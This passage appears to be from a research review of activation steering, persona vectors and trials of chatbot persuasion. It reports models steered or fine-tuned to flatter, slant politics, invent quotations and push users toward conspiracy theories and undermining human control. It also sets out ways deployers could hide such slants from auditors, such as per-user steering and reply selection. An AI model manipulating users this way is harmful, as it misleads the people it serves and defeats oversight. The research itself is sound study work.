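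If a model has several partisan directions, a company that removes only one could make the bias worse. As an invented example, suppose the slant of an answer is 3a + 2b, where positive numbers lean right, a is the activation along the direction the probe found, and b is the activation along one it missed. If a and b are both 1, removing a cuts the slant from 5 to 2. But if a is 1 and b is −1, removing a changes the slant from 1 to −2, so the answer leans left by more than it had leaned right. In both cases the probe would then read zero, and a company that relied on it would report that the bias was gone.

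A score of zero also doesn't correspond to neutral text. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam gave the unsteered chat model 84 prompts, and its answers were balanced throughout, but their average score was 0.169, on the Republican side. About two-thirds of that came from a constant that reflects the congressional tweets Tam used for the analysis. Most of the rest came from a feature that responds to formal writing with numbered points. The chat model writes in that style whatever the topic, and Republicans happened to use it more in those tweets.

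The same paper compares the chat model with its base model, the version before Meta trains it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. The base model often took sides, for example by calling Medicare for All a disaster, while the chat model listed arguments or described the policy. Yet the chat model still contains the partisan direction, and pushing along it produced the one-sided text in Tam's first study. Tam calls this neutrality functional but not structural, because training changed what the model does with its partisan information but didn't delete it.

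The chat model is evidently harder to tilt than the base model, but Tam's experiment does not show that it would withstand a stronger push. Tam pushed both models along two narrower directions, one for attacks on the Biden administration and another for progressive advocacy. The base model's text followed the push, while the chat model's stayed balanced. These pushes moved the partisan score by at most 1.5 points, whereas pushing equally hard along the full partisan direction moved it by 12.

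A company that says it has removed political bias from its chatbot may therefore be right about the chatbot's current answers. To support the claim, the company would need to test those answers on new questions in several formats, because neither deleting a direction nor getting a probe score of zero is enough. Even good results would not show that the model had lost the ability to take sides, and the company could later bring the slant back by steering the model, without retraining it.

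*Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) describes steering models in several languages towards the neutral point of a political test, with success defined as a reduction in the size of the bias score. A deployer who wanted a slant could use the same kind of vector with a different target.

### Differences in model size and method

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) extended this work to other languages in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*. They gave seven open models the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 statements that respondents rate by how far they agree, in 14 languages. Within each family of models, the larger ones gave more left-wing and libertarian answers. The researchers then shifted the answers in English, French, Romanian, Slovenian and Turkish by steering attention heads.

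The broadest study of steering appeared in *Science* in February 2026. According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, the researchers looked for 512 concepts, grouped into fears, kinds of expert, moods, favourite places and personas. Politics was not one of these groups, but UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that the method can also strengthen political bias and conspiracy thinking. In one example, a model claimed that the COVID vaccine was poisonous.

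| Study | Models | How the researchers found the direction | What they steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tam | One, with 8 billion weights | Probe trained on politicians' tweets | Completions of 150 sentence openings |
| Kim and colleagues | Three, with about 7 billion | Probes trained on politicians' voting records | 1,134 short statements |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | Seven tested for slant, with 8 to 70 billion | Difference between average activations for opposing positions | Answers to a multiple-choice test |
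| *Science* study (UC San Diego) | Several, including some of the largest open models | An algorithm that learns patterns from example prompts | 512 concepts, plus political examples |

All four found that adding a direction to the activations can change a model's political output, but they derived the direction in different ways, and the choice of method can matter a good deal. Tam tried the difference between the average Republican and Democratic activations, which separated the tweets with an AUC of only 0.715. Yet Gurgurov and colleagues steered successfully with a difference of averages, and they cite earlier research in which it steered better than a trained probe's direction. A probe can classify accurately by relying on activations that later layers ignore, so the best direction for detecting a property may not be the best one for changing it.

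The multilingual results have a further limitation, because a test that forces the model to agree or disagree rules out a balanced answer. Tam points out that a model may look left-wing on such a test but give both sides when it can answer freely.

Whether larger models are easier to steer politically is still unclear. Tam suggests that they might spread partisanship over several layers or resist the intervention. The *Science* study found newer and larger models more steerable, but that result concerns concepts in general. Size is probably not the only factor. Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) tested two open models and found that one switched easily between liberal and conservative views while the other resisted. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that steering's reliability varies with the concept, the wording of the prompt and the layer.

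### How far the results apply to a working chatbot

Kim and colleagues warn that companies offering AI products could use their method to give deliberately biased answers. Outside researchers lack the access to try this on closed models, and the *Science* team could not test its method on commercial models such as Claude. The political evidence therefore comes from open models, most of them far smaller than the leading chatbots.

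The tests also differ from ordinary conversation. Kim and colleagues began each of the model's answers with "I believe that", which nearly forces it to give an opinion. Tam's models completed sentences, and many of the results resembled fragments of web pages, with headlines and bylines. In the companion paper, Tam gave the unsteered chat model similar openings, and it responded with balanced summaries.

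This difference matters for the invented quotations because Tam's examples compare the model pushed left, pushed right and with the direction removed, but do not include its untouched answers to the same prompts. With the direction removed, the model also invented an opinion column and credited it to the lawyer Jonathan Turley. Steering clearly influenced which names the model used, but the examples do not show how often it would have invented a source without steering.

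None of these studies measured whether the text changed anyone's opinion. Kim and colleagues came closest when they had ten people with a mix of political views rate the slant of 21 statements. The raters' average scores agreed closely with GPT-4o's (0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). People who were looking for a slant could evidently see it. That is a problem for a deployer who wants to hide one, though most users would not be looking.

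False quotations might also reveal that a deployer has steered the model. A reader can search for the quotation, and the politician named has a strong reason to complain. Tam is more worried that people will believe such quotations, because they look authoritative and are hard to check. Most readers could accept a false quotation while a few expose it. But chatbots also invent sources without steering, so a false quotation would not by itself prove that someone had steered the model.

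In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a model steered to the right wrote that people should be able to marry someone of either sex and then, in the same statement, that marriage should be between a man and a woman. In their examples on gun control and climate change, the models wrote much longer statements when steered left than when steered right.

Tam also tried five questions that were not openly political. Steering barely changed the answers about cars and home energy, but it did change those about where to live in the United States. When steered left, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle. When steered right, it suggested Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa, and stressed their low costs. Both lists are reasonable, and a user would see only one of them, so they would have no way to tell from the answer that it was slanted.

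## Persona vectors, and steering compared with prompts and fine-tuning

Tam needed a large collection of tweets to find a partisan direction, and Kim and colleagues needed politicians' voting records. In August 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, published *Persona vectors*, which describes a method that needs only a trait's name and a short description of it. The paper concentrates on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), with further experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. The researchers used two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

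### From a written description to a vector

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, reused the method and give its details. For sycophancy, it works like this:

1. Software turns the description into five instructions to flatter, five instructions to do the opposite, and 40 questions that give the model a chance to do either. Half of the questions are for building the vector and half are for testing it.
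2. The model answers each of the 20 building questions under each of the ten instructions, ten times over. This produces 1,000 answers that should flatter and 1,000 that should not.
3. A second model scores every answer. The researchers discard incoherent answers and any in which the model failed to follow the instruction.
4. The researchers average the model's activations over the remaining flattering answers, do the same for the others, and subtract the second average from the first.

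The result is the persona vector. When the researchers add it during an ordinary conversation, the model flatters the user even though nothing in the prompt tells it to.

According to Anthropic, the method can in principle produce a vector for any definable trait. Its four steps are not specific to personality, so a deployer could describe a trait such as "presents one party's tax policy as common sense" and run the same software. Anthropic did not test a political trait, but Tam and others found partisan directions, so some political traits would probably work.

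### Running the protective uses in reverse

Anthropic presents persona vectors as a way to keep models well behaved, and describes four uses for them. A company could easily adapt each use to make a model flatter its users.

Engineers can first use a persona vector to monitor a model. They measure how far the activations lie along the vector, and a high value before the model starts to answer predicts that the answer will show the trait. Anthropic suggests this could help users, since a model with a very active sycophancy vector may not be giving them a straight answer. A company that wanted its model to flatter users could track the same value and add more of the vector whenever it dropped.

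Reversing the direction of steering requires changing only the sign of the strength, as in the standard recipe that *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) gives for a sycophancy vector.

Engineers can also screen training data by estimating how much each example would push the model along the vector. Anthropic did this with a large public collection of real chatbot conversations. To check the estimates, it trained models on the highest-scoring conversations, the lowest-scoring ones and a random selection. The conversations that scored highest for sycophancy produced the most sycophantic models, even after a filter had removed those that openly showed the trait. A company could use the same procedure to make a model sycophantic on purpose, and a reviewer who read the training conversations might not notice any flattery.

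In preventative steering, one of the options that Bhalla and colleagues list, engineers add the sycophancy vector while training on flattering data and remove it afterwards. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the data shows flattery at level 5 and the model starts at level 1. Ordinary training changes the weights to add the missing 4. If the vector adds 3, the weights only have to add 1, and the model drops to level 2 once the engineers remove the vector. If they subtract the vector instead, the model starts training at −2 and the weights have to add 7. Removing the subtraction then leaves the model at level 8, more flattering than its training data. The effects don't add up this exactly in real training, but Bhalla and colleagues found that steering against a trait during training strengthens it. *VSPO* (2026) likewise builds steering into reinforcement learning so that the behaviour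 lasts after training.

Preventative steering damages a model less than steering it after training. In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 recent facts. Its accuracy on them rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also hallucinated more. Subtracting the hallucination vector after training returned hallucination to its original level but cut accuracy on the new facts to 37%. Preventative steering reduced hallucination just as much and left accuracy at 79%.

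Preventative steering does not always work well, though. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on flattering data. Even with the strongest preventative steering they tried, the models' sycophancy scores were 28%, 60% and 76%. Steering also changed how the models handled harmful requests, while their scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. On Llama, preventative steering with the hallucination vector cut the success rate of attempts to extract harmful answers from 61% to 22% but left the hallucination score at about 95%, so a vector named after one trait can evidently have a bigger effect on something else. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

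### Storing a steered leaning in the weights

Xu and colleagues showed that adding a fixed vector has the same effect as changing a bias term, so a company can store a leaning produced by steering in the model file itself. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes making this change at the end of every layer, after which the edited model runs on ordinary software.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) appears to contradict this by stating that a constant offset cannot be absorbed into the weights. That is true of the weight matrix W, which multiplies its input and so cannot add the same amount every time. A bias term could add the offset, but Llama 3 models have none at this point. An engineer would have to add one, and an auditor who compared the file with Meta's original could spot it. Deleting a direction d leaves less of a trace because it only changes the existing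 weights, replacing W with W′ = W − ddᵀW.

Adding vectors to a model's layers can reproduce much of what fine-tuning does. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one added vector per layer and left the original weights unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 66% to 87%, the same as with full fine-tuning. The base version of the model reached 70% with the vectors and 76% with full fine-tuning.

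*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) is more closely related to flattery. It describes taking the average difference between the activations of a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and those of its base model, then adding that difference to the base model's activations at a single layer. This raised the rate at which the base model gave in to cues in the prompt from 0.18 to 0.87. A random vector of about the same size had no effect.

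Steering and fine-tuning are still not interchangeable. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that small changes to activations can have nearly the same effect as small changes to weights, but the steering trained in that paper adjusts to each input. A fixed vector pushes the model the same way whether the conversation is about tax or cooking. Fine-tuning can teach a model to slant only its answers on tax, which would be much harder for a tester to find.

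### Emergent Persuasion

Flattery may please users without leading them to any particular belief. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model with an altered character would try to persuade people without being told to. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 600 claims, ranging from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and incitements to violence. A simulated user expressed doubt about each claim, the model replied, and a judge model decided whether the reply tried to talk the user into believing the claim. The original version of this test orders the model to persuade, but Chang and colleagues only asked it to respond.

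The researchers first steered the model with the evil, sycophancy and hallucination vectors, at single layers and then at all layers together. The model took on each trait but attempted persuasion about as often as before. With the hallucination vector at a single layer, the rate of attempts rose from 24% to 28% on conspiracy claims but fell slightly in most other categories. Even a vector they built from 36 pairs of replies with and without persuasion attempts made no consistent difference.

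They then fine-tuned the model separately on two datasets. One contained about 1,000 arguments on 56 uncontroversial topics, from which the researchers had removed every deceptive argument. The other contained replies in the voice of a stereotypically evil assistant. The table gives the percentage of claims on which each model tried to persuade the user.

| Kind of claim | Original model | After harmless persuasion data | After "evil" data |
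|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless facts | 91 | 93 | 6 |
| Harmless opinions | 59 | 72 | 29 |
| Conspiracy theories | 23 | 59 | 70 |
| Controversial issues | 78 | 77 | 30 |
| Undermining human control | 25 | 33 | 59 |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0 | 4 | 82 |

The conspiracy result is the most worrying, because nothing in the harmless dataset promoted conspiracies. The model had apparently learned a general tendency to take sides. When asked about fresh and bottled juice, the original model listed merits of both, while the fine-tuned one asserted that fresh juice tasted better. A company that trained a shopping assistant to sell more effectively could unintentionally give it the same tendency in conversations about politics or medicine.

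Some of the other increases are less certain. If the 600 claims are spread evenly, each category has about 100, so chance could easily produce a rise from 25% to 33% or from 0% to 4%, but not plausibly one from 23% to 59%. The test also counts only attempts to persuade the user that a claim is true. The evil model may have scored low on controversial issues because it argued against the claims, which the test would not have recorded.

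The study used one small model and one persuasion dataset. Its users were simulated, so it measured attempts to persuade rather than their effects, and no person checked the judge model's decisions. Chang and colleagues showed only that steering a model to be more flattering or more malicious did not, in this case, also make it try to persuade users. Steering can still slant answers, since Tam and Kim and colleagues changed what their models argued by steering along political directions. Other researchers have trained models for persuasion and tested them on real people.

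### Reliability and side effects

How well steering works depends heavily on the target behaviour. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, using GPT-4.1 to score the answers from 0 to 100. Steering did slightly better on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and on misbehaviour such as deception and sycophancy (71.3 against 69.4). It did far worse at imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1), which requires knowing about the person as well as copying their manner. Sycophancy was among the easiest behaviours to strengthen with steering.

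Steering also greatly reduced output quality in this study. The average relevance score was 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. But Bas and Novak averaged these scores over all trials, with steering strengths from 1 to 20. The traits peaked at low to moderate strengths, so a deployer who tuned the strength carefully would lose less quality.

Steering works less well for narrow targets than for broad ones. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports tests on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, at three levels of detail. Prompting scored around 3.0 at every level. Steering with a difference of averages, the calculation behind persona vectors, scored 2.76 at the broadest level and 0.07 at the most detailed. A deployer could probably steer a chatbot towards a friendlier view of business, but would need a prompt or training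 to make it argue for a particular clause in a bill.

Heyman and Vandeputte offer an explanation for the gap. They found that an instruction to flatter changes a model's activations strongly at some words and hardly at all at others, while ordinary steering pushes equally hard at every word. When they compared methods at the same level of coherence on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompting scored 95.7 for the target traits and a standard persona vector scored 30.2. A version that learned how hard to push at each word, at every layer, scored 96.4.

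That improved version looks less impressive when researchers measure more kinds of damage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma models and measured effects on fluency, knowledge, reasoning, social bias and safety. No steering method made a model express the target more strongly than the best prompting method did without causing more side effects overall. The figures below are for the smaller model answering in English, and each is a change on a scale from 0 to 2.

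| Method | Gain in the target | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Steering, with strength learned for each word | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Steering, with a difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Fine-tuning was disruptive too, although Yang and colleagues were able to test full fine-tuning on only 13 targets, compared with 50 for the other methods. Both of their models are also small and old by current standards.

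The side effects of steering are hard to predict from the vectors themselves. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of how strongly one behaviour affected another. A company that checked only whether its "warmth" vector pointed away from its "sycophancy" vector could still make the model more sycophantic.

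Results from one model may not carry over to another. Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, took a direction that controlled errors of judgement in an ordinary chat model and found that it worked poorly in a related model trained to reason step by step. Most leading chatbots now reason this way. Braun (2026) points out in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that even within one model, a vector that works on average can have very different effects on different inputs.

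### Cost and resistance to being overridden

All three methods are cheap for a company that already runs a model. Writing a prompt takes minutes, and computing a steering vector takes only a little longer. Chang and colleagues' fine-tuning runs took at most four hours on one graphics processor, although fine-tuning a leading model would take far more computing power.

Steering is easier to vary from one user to another than prompting or fine-tuning. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, that lets an operator set the vector, layers and strength separately for each request. Prompts can also differ between users, but an instruction like "be somewhat warmer" is imprecise, and Kirk and colleagues chose steering partly because it gives finer control. Fine-tuning would require a separate version of the model, or at least a separate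 set of added weights, for each setting.

Prompts are the easiest to override, because users can argue with the instructions or trick the model into ignoring them. In Kirk and colleagues' simulations, a user's request for less warmth nearly erased a prompted persona but barely affected a strongly steered one. None of these studies includes the same test on a fine-tuned persona.

Models sometimes resist steering without being told to. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards subjects unrelated to the question. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B about probability while steering it towards body positions. It began to write about standing and sitting, said it had made a mistake, and returned to probability. The model recovered like this in 3.8% of its steered answers, and in 14.8% when the prompt told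 it to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself drifting. Four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time.

This self-correction offers users little protection against a political slant. McKenzie and colleagues steered the model strongly enough to ruin most first attempts, and an answer about body positions is more obviously wrong than a one-sided answer about tax. An unsteered model given the same kind of off-topic opening corrected itself more often than the steered one. This suggests that the steered model was mostly reacting to the text it had written, not to the steering, and a subtle slant would give it much less to react to.

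### One vector, four tasks

Most work on steering assumes that a direction stands for a concept and that the steering strength sets how much of that concept the model expresses. Researchers call the first assumption the linear representation hypothesis. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) gives two counterexamples. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards one of four different tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, depending only on which of four strengths multiplies it. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but their sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

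One objection is that these vectors are artificial. Hewitt optimised them to behave strangely, and a vector made by averaging activations from real answers might never do so. Hewitt replies that such averages are odd objects too, and that nobody has defined "natural" in a way that would exclude the counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that the experiments do not rule out some directions being linear. Kirk and colleagues' participants, for instance, perceived steadily more relationship-seeking as the strength rose from −1 to +1. The hypothesis therefore remains a useful approximation in many cases, but a company or regulator cannot simply assume that it holds.

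Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many different vectors can produce indistinguishable behaviour, so a vector that makes a model flatter people may not be the model's own representation of flattery.

A vector's label therefore does little to prove a deployer's claims about its product. A company could truthfully show that a vector makes its chatbot more cheerful at a strength of 1, then run it at 3, where it has a different effect. Two vectors that each passed a review could also cause unwanted behavior when combined. The only reliable test is to examine the chatbot's answers with the same vectors, at the same strengths, that users will get.

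### Whether steering gives a deployer anything new

The evidence mostly supports the sceptical view that a company can slant its chatbot without persona vectors or steering. On this view, a paragraph in the system prompt will usually produce better prose than steering, and fine-tuning can produce a slant that is just as invisible to users and applies only to chosen topics. Ordinary steering with a fixed vector is weaker than a good prompt for most targets, and the largest rise in persuasion attempts in Chang and colleagues' study came from fine-tuning.

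Steering adds control over the strength of the effect. A deployer can set a different strength for each user, or raise it for a week and then return it to zero, without writing an instruction that might leak or training a new model. Afterwards the model file is unchanged, and unless the company kept records of its settings, nothing shows what steering any particular user received. This control adds little for a deployer that wants the same permanent slant for everyone, but it is much more useful to one that wants to flatter lonely users more than others or to tilt answers only in the weeks before an election.

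## Trials of whether a slanted chatbot changes people's opinions

Most of the experiments on political and persona steering measured only what the models wrote. In several larger trials, researchers had chatbots argue with people about politics, money or health and measured whether those people changed their minds. The researchers slanted the chatbots by writing system prompts, fine-tuning the model or choosing among its draft replies, and none of the trials used steering vectors.

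The results still matter for steering because readers see only the text, so the same replies should have the same effect whether a vector or a prompt produced them. Ordinary steering tends to produce less coherent text than a good prompt, though, so it would probably persuade somewhat less. The closest evidence from steering itself is Kirk and colleagues' trial, where a warmer manner shifted beliefs about AI consciousness, but its results on political opinions have not yet been published.

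### How far an arguing chatbot moves people

The largest trials are the three experiments in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models in more than 91,000 persuasive conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

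Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, they moved people's opinions by 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among those who had initially disagreed with the statement. A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 10.5 points, compared with 6.9 points for a 200-word message written by the same model.

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

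| Change | Effect before the change, in points | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably of the same size but with different training by OpenAI | 8.6 | +3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several drafts, open models | 7.3 | +2.3 |
| The same, commercial models | 9.8 | +0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 8.3 | +2.3 |
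| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training (an estimate) | 10.6 | +1.6 |
| Information about the individual user | 8.5 | +0.4 |

Instructing the model to use facts raised persuasiveness by 27%, the largest gain from prompting. Post-training raised it by as much as 51%. For instance, Hackenburg and colleagues used it to raise the effect of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

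Hackenburg and colleagues made chatbots more persuasive by selecting among their draft replies. They trained a copy of GPT-4o, called a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's view. In new conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted persuasiveness. If the drafts' persuasiveness followed a bell curve and the reward model ranked them perfectly, the best of 12 would on average be 1.6 standard deviations above a typical draft. The gain therefore depends on how much the drafts differ in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models gained less because their drafts were more alike.

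A company could add reply selection to an existing chatbot without changing the model's weights or its system prompt, so an auditor who examined only the model and the prompt would miss it. Fine-tuning the open models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance.

Personalisation had less effect than public debate about "microtargeting" suggests. The researchers gave some models the person's starting opinion and reasons, and sometimes their age, party and other details, but no method added more than 1 point. A company is therefore less likely to gain much by tailoring its arguments to each user. It could still gain by choosing which users receive slanted answers, but these experiments did not test that.

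### More claims, and more false ones

The most persuasive models made the most checkable factual claims. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw people out sympathetically before making their case, were less persuasive than models simply told to persuade.

Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Fact-checking software, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims accurate. But the newer GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to rely on facts and evidence. The researchers also estimated that if a company combined the most effective methods, its chatbot would move people by 15.9 points and 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

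The false claims were probably a by-product rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A deployer can therefore get a similar effect without lying, by using many true facts that all favour one side. Fact-checking the answers would not reveal the slant.

A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea that volume matters. It compared newer models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours, moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more than that. The AI replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the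 researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than coached debaters.

Participants in this study could hardly tell when a persuader was wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of just 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Users are therefore unlikely to be much of a check on a slanted chatbot, even when some of its claims are false.

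### Having a leaning and arguing a side

In all of these conversations, the researchers had instructed the model to persuade. Commercial chatbots usually have political leanings without being instructed to, and whether those leanings influence users is a separate question. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested both situations in one experiment.

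They first put survey questions to 43 models to find out which leaned furthest left or right on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Then 1,523 Americans considered one policy proposal on each topic. For each proposal, software randomly gave the participant one of the following:

- a model with a known leaning and no instruction except to stay on topic and behave naturally;
- a model with a known leaning and a hidden instruction to argue for its side;
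- a model with an instruction to present both sides;
- no conversation at all.

Each conversation lasted three minutes, after which the participant chose to support or oppose the proposal.

Across the leaning models, with and without instructions, people moved towards the model's side by an average of 3.5 percentage points, with an odds ratio of 1.48. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The ratio compares people who talked to a conservative-leaning model with people who talked to a liberal-leaning one, so it combines two effects in opposite directions. One of these effects multiplies the odds of choosing the model's side by about √1.48, or 1.22. That raises the chance of choosing that side from 50% to 55% for someone who is evenly split, but only from 90% to 92% for someone who already strongly favours it. The average effect is smaller than 5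 points because many people have firm views on these topics.

The combined figure of 3.5 points is misleading on its own because it averages two groups of models, and the whole effect came from those with hidden instructions. The models left to behave naturally had an odds ratio of 0.98 and an average effect of −0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The instructed models moved people 10.6 points more than the natural ones did. The combined figure would have been higher if the researchers had run fewer of the natural conversations.

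In this experiment, the leanings that models already had made no detectable difference to users, while a short hidden instruction made a large one. This matters more for a covert tilt than any other result in these trials, because it weakens the defense that a company with a slanted chatbot could truthfully offer, that every model leans somewhere. Aldahoul and colleagues also found no sign that people who knew AI chatbots well, or followed more news, were harder to persuade. People were persuaded less when the model argued against their own party.

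The null result for natural leanings doesn't rule out a small effect. The confidence interval for the odds ratio reaches 1.17, which would shift an evenly split person by about 2 points. The researchers also chose the models by their one-word answers to survey questions, which may not match how the models talk freely, so some participants may have seen little of the leaning.

A mild steering vector might produce a chatbot between the two conditions, one that never argues openly but keeps choosing facts and examples that favour one side. Neither Aldahoul and colleagues nor Hackenburg and colleagues tested this form, though a careful deployer would probably prefer it.

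### Hidden aims in advice about money, health and daily life

Shen and colleagues studied hidden aims outside politics. Participants asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely. In some conversations, a hidden prompt told the model to serve the company's interests, for instance by encouraging emotional reliance, overwork, unnecessary spending or the sharing of personal data. Other conversations had a benign hidden aim, such as pointing out cheaper options, or no hidden aim. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

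Ratings rose by an average of 3.3 points out of 100 across all the conversations, including the benign ones, so this figure does not isolate the effect of a harmful aim. The median change was close to zero and the standard deviation was about 22, so many people's ratings barely changed while some changed a great deal.

Because tools for detecting manipulative tactics had tracked these changes poorly, Shen and colleagues asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the conversation and the starting rating. This worked better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, but even the best model accounted for only about a fifth of the variation, and its predictions missed by 14 points on average. According to the paper's abstract, the models underestimated how far people would move, but in the detailed results GPT-4o predicted too little change while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama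 3.1 predicted too much. An auditor could use such predictions to decide which conversations to examine first, but not to measure harm.

Google DeepMind's method, which Akbulut and colleagues applied to Gemini 3 Pro, measures manipulative tactics and their effects separately. "Propensity" is the share of replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. "Efficacy" is how much more often people change their beliefs or actions after talking to the model than a comparison group does after reading one-sided information cards. The researchers use "steering" to mean system prompts. They gave the model a hidden goal in both treatments, and told it in one to use manipulative tactics and in the other not to deceive people or invent information.

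Participants in Britain, the United States and India discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. They could then act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. The petitions, investment funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end.

On public policy, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or persuaded them to sign a petition, and both did better than the cards. Adding guilt and fear to the hidden goal brought no clear benefit. Shen and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier experiment by Sabour and others, in which hidden aims alone influenced decisions nearly as much as hidden aims combined with explicit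 psychological tactics.

The results differed for other subjects. In the investment task, the version with manipulative instructions was better at strengthening views that people already held. In the supplement task, it was the only version that beat the cards at reversing people's preferences. The version with just a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening them. Results from India also differed from the British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tested its chatbot for manipulation on one subject in one country would therefore learn little about how it affects users on other subjects or in other countries.

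The DeepMind method also has gaps. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations and used another language model as the judge. The comparison group also read one-sided material, so the results measure how much a chatbot adds to the effect of that material, not how much it changes the opinions of people who have read nothing.

### How long the effects last

In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. In their 2026 study, 2,782 people rated the issues again 5 to 10 months after their conversations, most often after about 10. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

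If 60% of the remaining shift in opinion faded every month, almost none would be left after ten months. Together, the two studies suggest that most of the shift fades quickly and a small part lasts much longer, although they used different models and participants.

A lasting effect also helps answer the common doubt that participants in such experiments merely give the answer they think the researchers want. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this tendency would be unlikely to show up many months later. But 1.9 points is a small shift, and its confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.3.

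Effects on behaviour faded as well. In one of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while talking to professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Paid attention, rival voices and repeated use

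Effects may well be smaller outside these experiments, because the participants were paid volunteers discussing an issue that someone else had usually chosen. In the 2026 study, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and few people would spend that long discussing transport policy with a chatbot in their own time. However, payment does not explain all of the participants' attention. In the 2025 trials, people could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they averaged seven.

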